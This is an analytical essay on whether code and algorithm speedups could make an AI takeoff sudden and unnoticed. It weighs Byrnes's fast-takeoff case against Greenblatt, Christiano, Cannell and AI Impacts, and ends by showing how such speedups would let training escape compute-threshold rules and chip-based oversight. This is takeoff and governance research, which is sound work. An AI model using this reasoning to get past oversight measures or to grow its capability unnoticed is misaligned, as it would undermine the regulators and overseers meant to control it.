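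The PyTorch program cannot run 1,000 times faster on the same chip, because even perfect code would make it only 50 times faster. The high estimate is a 25-fold speedup, and a custom chip that made the entire job another 10 times faster would raise the total to 250. The tuned program falls short of a 1,000-fold speedup by a factor of several hundred.

If good code reaches 40 per cent utilisation, the formula allows a 1,000-fold gain only when the original code runs at 0.04 per cent or less and the unavoidable part takes less than a thousandth of the running time. WaveNet's early code came close to those conditions because it did tiny amounts of arithmetic between long waits. The brain simulation on the RTX 4090 also ran at 0.04 per cent, but it can't gain 1,000-fold because its sparse work keeps *U* far below 40 per cent.

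The commenter's example makes the figure harder to defend. In it, the first system runs on $100 million of hardware, which is more than single-threaded Python can use. The program would need a fair amount of engineering to divide its work among thousands of chips before it could run at all. At 0.04 per cent utilisation, the owners would be getting the peak output of $40,000 worth of chips from a $100 million purchase, and they would have good reason to look for the cause before the system became impressive. A system of that size more likely starts somewhere between the PyTorch prototype and the tuned one, where the middle estimates put the speedup from better code at 1.25 to 10 times.

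## Whether the speedup would make AI takeoff a surprise

Better code could make a small, crude prototype hundreds of times faster, but a system that already fills a data centre has much less to gain. The biggest speedups are therefore open to small groups that hardly anyone is watching. For such a speedup to cause a surprise takeoff, six things have to be true:

1. Somebody finds a new kind of learning algorithm that can lead to AI beyond human ability.
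2. The first program that uses it runs far more slowly than existing chips allow.
3. The slowness makes the system look weak, so few people outside the project take notice.
4. Engineers or AI agents make the program perhaps 100 times faster within months.
5. The extra speed is enough to carry the system past human level.
6. All this happens before governments, rival companies or safety researchers can react.

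People disagree most about whether such an algorithm exists (premise 1), whether its weaker versions would go unnoticed (premise 3) and how much time others would have to react (premise 6). Measured speedups are relevant to premises 2 and 4. Premise 5 depends on how speed converts into ability, and there is little evidence on that.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues for a sudden takeoff ("foom"). Byrnes expects superintelligence (AI that reasons much better and faster than people in almost every field) to come from a brain-like learning algorithm, not from large language models.

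The main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. People have used it, with no change in its design, to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. Nobody yet knows how it works, so researchers must have missed something important about learning.

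Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI's GPT-4 needed in 2022. He also guesses that once the method first did something impressive, superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, puts that gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the gap to last at most two calendar years, and a single training run could go from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week.

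The gap is small because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which quickly gives them useful abilities. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did in Go, and improve from there. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it from surpassing people would also stop it from doing impressive work at all.

Byrnes expects developers to make the easy efficiency gains early, while the method still seems irrelevant, because nobody would wait through a year of training if a few months of engineering could shorten it drastically. If he is right, the speedup will come before outsiders are impressed, so it can't be what surprises them.

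Byrnes's figures support that order. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² operations. Byrnes thinks researchers would more likely use about ten H100s than one gaming card. Ten H100s can do about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the training would take 23 days at peak speed and about two months at 40 per cent utilisation. At 1 per cent, it would take more than six years. A team with code that slow would have to speed it up before anyone, including the team, could find out what the method can do.

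Byrnes used to allow more time for engineering. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he guessed that going from rough research code to polished, large-scale systems would take three to six years. Deep learning had taken about seven, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, but a new method could reuse many of the tools and skills. The 2021 estimate is compatible with the 2025 one because it starts when researchers understand the algorithm, while the 2025 one starts when the algorithm first does something impressive, and years of polishing could fit in between.

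Understanding the algorithm would itself bring some of the savings. In an example from the 2021 essay, a ring of 30 neurons sends a wave of activity around itself. A crude program might simulate all 30, but a programmer who knew what the ring was for could replace it with one line that computes a sine wave.

In 2026 Byrnes added an argument from the history of language models. Takeoff will be slow if a method improves through thousands of small discoveries over many years, but nothing slows it if people soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds modest support for the faster pattern, partly because there is a limit to how much optimisation can achieve. In a July 2026 note added to the 2025 essay, Byrnes says that any long tail of improvements in language models comes from their reliance on data and computing, which a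 brain-like algorithm would not share. Byrnes doesn't think this kind of analogy is strong evidence either way.

### What language models have done since

In June 2025 Byrnes predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence. Byrnes thought they would never, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, and expected them to remain research aids, like a search engine or a code library, rather than become autonomous researchers.

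The prediction about research aids already looks too low. By late 2026, agents had tuned GPU kernels for three weeks without human help, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had made a training program 70 times faster on average. But this falls short of running a billion-dollar company, and METR thought that even Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Whether language models can reach superintelligence is still unknown.

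Better language models could strengthen or weaken the case that takeoff would be a surprise. They make a rapid speedup more plausible, since agents could tune a new algorithm in days or weeks. They also mean that a new method has to do something language models can't before it impresses anyone. By Byrnes's reasoning, that leaves even less work between the first impressive result and superintelligence. But if language models discover the new algorithm, or surpass people first, people will already be watching AI closely when the algorithm arrives.

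### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 1* in a comment. He expects developers to have a weaker version of any new method before a complete one and to combine it with language models, so progress would partly continue existing trends. He also expects them to run it on large clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more hardware will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

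Byrnes had asked what could slow progress once a method works. Greenblatt answered that the first version to match top experts might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much computing as a brain uses in a lifetime, and that getting it down to the brain's level would take a while.

The difference in project size would be easy to see from outside. An estimate discussed in Byrnes's 2021 essay puts 30 years of brain activity at about 10²⁴ operations, which 20 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could do in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. A method 1,000 times less efficient would need 20,000 chips for a year.

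If Greenblatt is counting operations, as is usual, the whole factor of 1,000 would have to come from better methods rather than better code. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, as Epoch AI thinks possible for language models, the gap would take three years to close, though AI researchers might close it sooner.

Greenblatt also doubts that developers could perfect a simple algorithm quickly. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, he says, yet developing it took many years. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the human range of ability. He sees no reason why developers couldn't train a brain-like system partly by imitation, which would make it useful earlier, while it was still less capable.

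Byrnes responds to the last point in his essay. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means rather than simply learning to repeat it, and deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one to copy. On this view, imitation would add only what language models can already do. But Greenblatt's argument doesn't require the hybrid to resemble a brain. If the hybrid were useful for anything new, that would be enough to give outsiders some warning.

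Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the general case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of human-level AI would already have enormous effects. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thought everyone would know something extraordinary was happening by the time AI surpassed people.

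A program that runs 100 times too slowly is one kind of worse version. If good code would let a system do an expert's work for $10 an hour, crude code would raise the price to $1,000. Few people would pay that for routine jobs, but some companies would pay it for a first-rate chip designer. Slow inference therefore makes a system expensive without hiding what it can do. Premise 3 is plausible only for slow training, which hides a system's abilities because the developers can't afford to train it far enough to show them.

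The usual objection to Christiano is that people are vastly more capable than chimpanzees, though only small biological changes separate them. He replied that evolution never selected for the ability to do science, whereas developers select for usefulness at every step. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

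### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI and finds none convincing. One is that developers can copy a finished program onto many machines at once. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread just as quickly, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Fast copying can only amplify a jump that has some other cause. The same seems true of fast code. If the previous system was nearly as good and its developers had tuned it too, the new one will not stand out.

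Two surveys of past progress also give some idea of how common jumps are. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, flight speeds and chess ratings, and measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. It found at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress in 12 of the trends, or 32 per cent. That share is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a stricter review confirmed a third of those, the share would be 8 per cent.

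The AI trends were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet appeared. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. A new learning algorithm might likewise jump ahead on one technical measure, such as how much it learns from each example, while the cost of useful work falls smoothly.

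Measured in years of normal progress, even a large speedup from better code is small. If the computing used to train AI grows fourfold a year, a 100-fold speedup equals 3.3 years of growth, while AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate jump. Ten years of growth would take a speedup of about a million times, the figure from the 2014 LessWrong discussion. But years are a misleading unit for such a fast-moving field, because three years of progress in AI can matter far more than ten years in bridge building.

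### Two conclusions from the same ceiling

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in graphics programming, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that programmers soon reach the limit of each new machine. In video games, for example, new hardware allowed better games every few years, and skilled programmers quickly learned what it could do. Even today, no programmer could make a modern game engine run on an Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Cannell concludes that a sudden gain of many factors of ten from software is unlikely.

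The time it takes to find speedups has varied. FlashAttention came five years after the transformer, despite heavy spending on training, while WaveNet became about 1,000 times faster through better code in 17 months. Programmers probably reach the limit of such speedups quickly when thousands of them compete for customers, as in video games, but we can infer little from that about a method that three people use.

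Cannell and Byrnes agree that people soon get close to the ceiling, but they draw opposite conclusions. Cannell infers that no large gain is left that could come as a surprise, while Byrnes infers that no long series of improvements would delay a new method. Their underlying disagreement is about premise 1, and measuring how fast programmers improve code can't settle it. Cannell thinks a radically better design probably doesn't exist, because evolution found similar solutions in many separate lineages and researchers have rediscovered them in neural networks. Cannell estimates that training human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure.

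### Converting speed into ability

Premise 5 requires an estimate of how much ability a given speedup adds. The table below uses two ways of counting years and two estimates of how much human-like ability a tenfold speedup adds. A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The calculations assume that developers use the whole speedup to train a better system.

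| Speedup | Years of computing growth at 4 times a year | Years of overall AI progress at 15 times a year | Standard deviations at 1.2 per tenfold | Standard deviations at 3 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 9 |

The fourfold rate is an assumption, and recent figures suggest it may be too high. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly in 2022. If training compute had grown fourfold each year, a comparable run in 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶. Between GPT-4 and those models, training compute grew by a factor of less than 1.5 a year. At that rate, a 100-fold speedup would equal more than 11 years of growth.

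Growth in computing also doesn't count improvements in algorithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Greenblatt, estimates that "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms, grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold speedup equals 1.7 years of progress. The same speedup can therefore equal anywhere from under two to over eleven years of progress, depending on what one counts.

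Algorithms also differ in how much they gain from more computing, and nobody knows how much an algorithm that doesn't exist yet would gain. According to curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, using 100 times as many operations reduces the avoidable part of a transformer's prediction error by 35 per cent, but an LSTM's by only 27 per cent.

The figure of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain also comes from Greenblatt, who attaches "huge error bars" to it. It rests partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models also gained about one standard deviation each in programming and mathematics contests. OpenAI said the last one used ten times as much compute as the one before. If that referred only to reinforcement learning, total compute rose by less, and the gain per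 tenfold increase was larger.

He assumes that a tenfold gain would bring not only the 1.2 standard deviations but also three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times faster. A 100-fold speedup would then give 2.4 standard deviations, nine times as many copies and about 1.6 times the speed. He proposed the rate for AI that already matches top human experts, so applying it to a weak prototype is a further guess.

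Other evidence gives higher rates. Greenblatt uses the link between brain size and IQ to estimate 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold gain, and AlphaGo Zero to estimate 2 to 4. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* equates the human range, from three standard deviations below average to three above, with a nearly hundredfold difference in compute, or about 3 standard deviations per tenfold difference.

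Whether premise 5 holds depends largely on which of these rates is right. In a profession of two million people, a gain of 2.4 standard deviations would move a worker of average ability to about 16,000th place, while a gain of 6 would move them past the best person in the profession. A speedup of 100 times could therefore produce either a very good professional or a system better than anyone in the profession.

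The higher rates may suit the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, since he compares it to AlphaZero. In the comment on Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to far beyond the best, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing, the same gain would take about 38,000 times as much. But Go may be unusually easy to master. Cannell points out that a tiny program can predict everything that happens on the board, which is hardly true of running a company.

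Another test, which doesn't use human variation, comes from Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, with a plausible range from 10 times to 100 million times. A speedup of 100 times would cover half of the best-guess gap on a logarithmic scale, and would cover the whole gap only if its true size is near the bottom of the range. Davidson assumes that AI keeps improving by present methods, so the gap could be narrower for a new kind of algorithm.

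Better code would probably make a system already running on a large cluster 1.25 to 10 times faster, which corresponds to at most 3 standard deviations in the table. That could take a system from average to excellent, or from nearly the best human level to well beyond it, but it wouldn't turn a useless system into a superhuman one.

### When the speedup happens

How much a speedup surprises people depends on when it comes.

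| When engineers tune the code | Speedup left after that | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| While the method seems irrelevant | Up to about 2 times | Papers and code that make an obscure method faster, then new abilities without a further large fall in running cost |
| After an impressive demonstration | About 3 to 25 times before tuning, little afterwards | A slow and expensive system that soon becomes cheap |
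| After a large training run | Usually under 2 times before tuning, perhaps 20 if the code was crude | A costly run with a modest result, then a much better system from the same cluster |

Engineers tuned several of the measured methods early. They sped up KAT and the sLSTM within a year, even though neither rivalled the best systems of its day. DeltaNet's slow code, however, lasted three years. Agents now do such work at much lower cost, so early tuning has probably become more common. If a method tuned this way later turned out to be dangerous, its abilities would surprise people, but they would already know about the speedup.

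WaveNet, for example, was tuned after an impressive demonstration. Listeners could hear how good it was in September 2016, and Google put a fast successor into its Assistant 13 months later. With agents doing the tuning, a similar speedup might take one or two weeks. Outsiders would have little time to react, but they would at least know what to watch. If the developers published the number of operations and the running time, anyone could calculate how much speed was left to gain.

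A speedup would be hardest to detect if it came after a large training run. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training at 2 per cent utilisation and gets a mediocre system. Engineers then raise utilisation to 40 per cent. The company can now do 20 times as much training for the same money, without ordering new hardware or drawing much more power. The next system would be about 1.6 standard deviations better at Greenblatt's rate and about 3.9 at the higher rate. Companies usually tune their code before spending that much, but one might not if it were hurrying to try a new method on a borrowed cluster built for language models.

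Outsiders would see this progress only if the developers let them. Byrnes expects that a small group with cheap training would not need customers or investors, and might reach superintelligence while still testing the system. Extra hardware could also matter more than better code. If such a method became public while its developers were using ten chips, a company with 10,000 could immediately run it with 1,000 times as much computing power.

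### Rules based on training computing

Many proposals for governing AI rely on hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two examples: tracking who owns AI chips, and requiring safety tests for systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It warns that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures outdated for the leading developers. How quickly this happens depends on whether the progress is in code or in methods.

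Suppose a rule applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Better code leaves the number of operations unchanged, so a model that was above the limit stays above it, but training it takes fewer chips. Performing 10²⁶ operations in a year takes about 79,000 Rubin chips at 1 per cent utilisation and about 2,000 at 40 per cent. Many more organisations could then afford to train models that the rule covers, and the regulator would have to find them all.

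A different problem is that a better algorithm can put a model with the same abilities well below the limit. If the algorithm needs a fortieth as many operations, a model that used to take 10²⁶ takes 2.5 × 10²⁴.

| What the rule depends on | Effect of code that runs 40 times faster | Effect of a method that needs a fortieth of the operations |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Still covers the same models, but they cost a fortieth as much to train | Misses models it used to cover |
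| Number of chips, or time spent on them | Misses models it used to cover | Misses models it used to cover |
| Tested abilities | Still covers the same models | Still covers the same models |

A regulator who estimates operations from chip records could also make a large error. If the regulator assumes 40 per cent utilisation but the program achieves only 1 per cent, the estimate will be 40 times too high. It will be 40 times too low if the regulator keeps using a measured figure of 1 per cent after the developer has tuned the code to reach 40 per cent.

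Limits on training also don't cover speedups in inference. If engineers cut the compute needed to run a finished model by a factor of 100, its owner can run 100 times as many copies on the same chips without a new training run to report.

Such a rule would not cover Byrnes's brain-like system even before any improvement in the method, because its training would use 2 × 10²² operations, a five-thousandth of the hypothetical limit. Forethought also suggests monitoring companies' research progress and testing the most powerful systems they use internally. That could work if a few large companies lead the field. But Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and he thinks that knowing where the large data centres are would help only a little.
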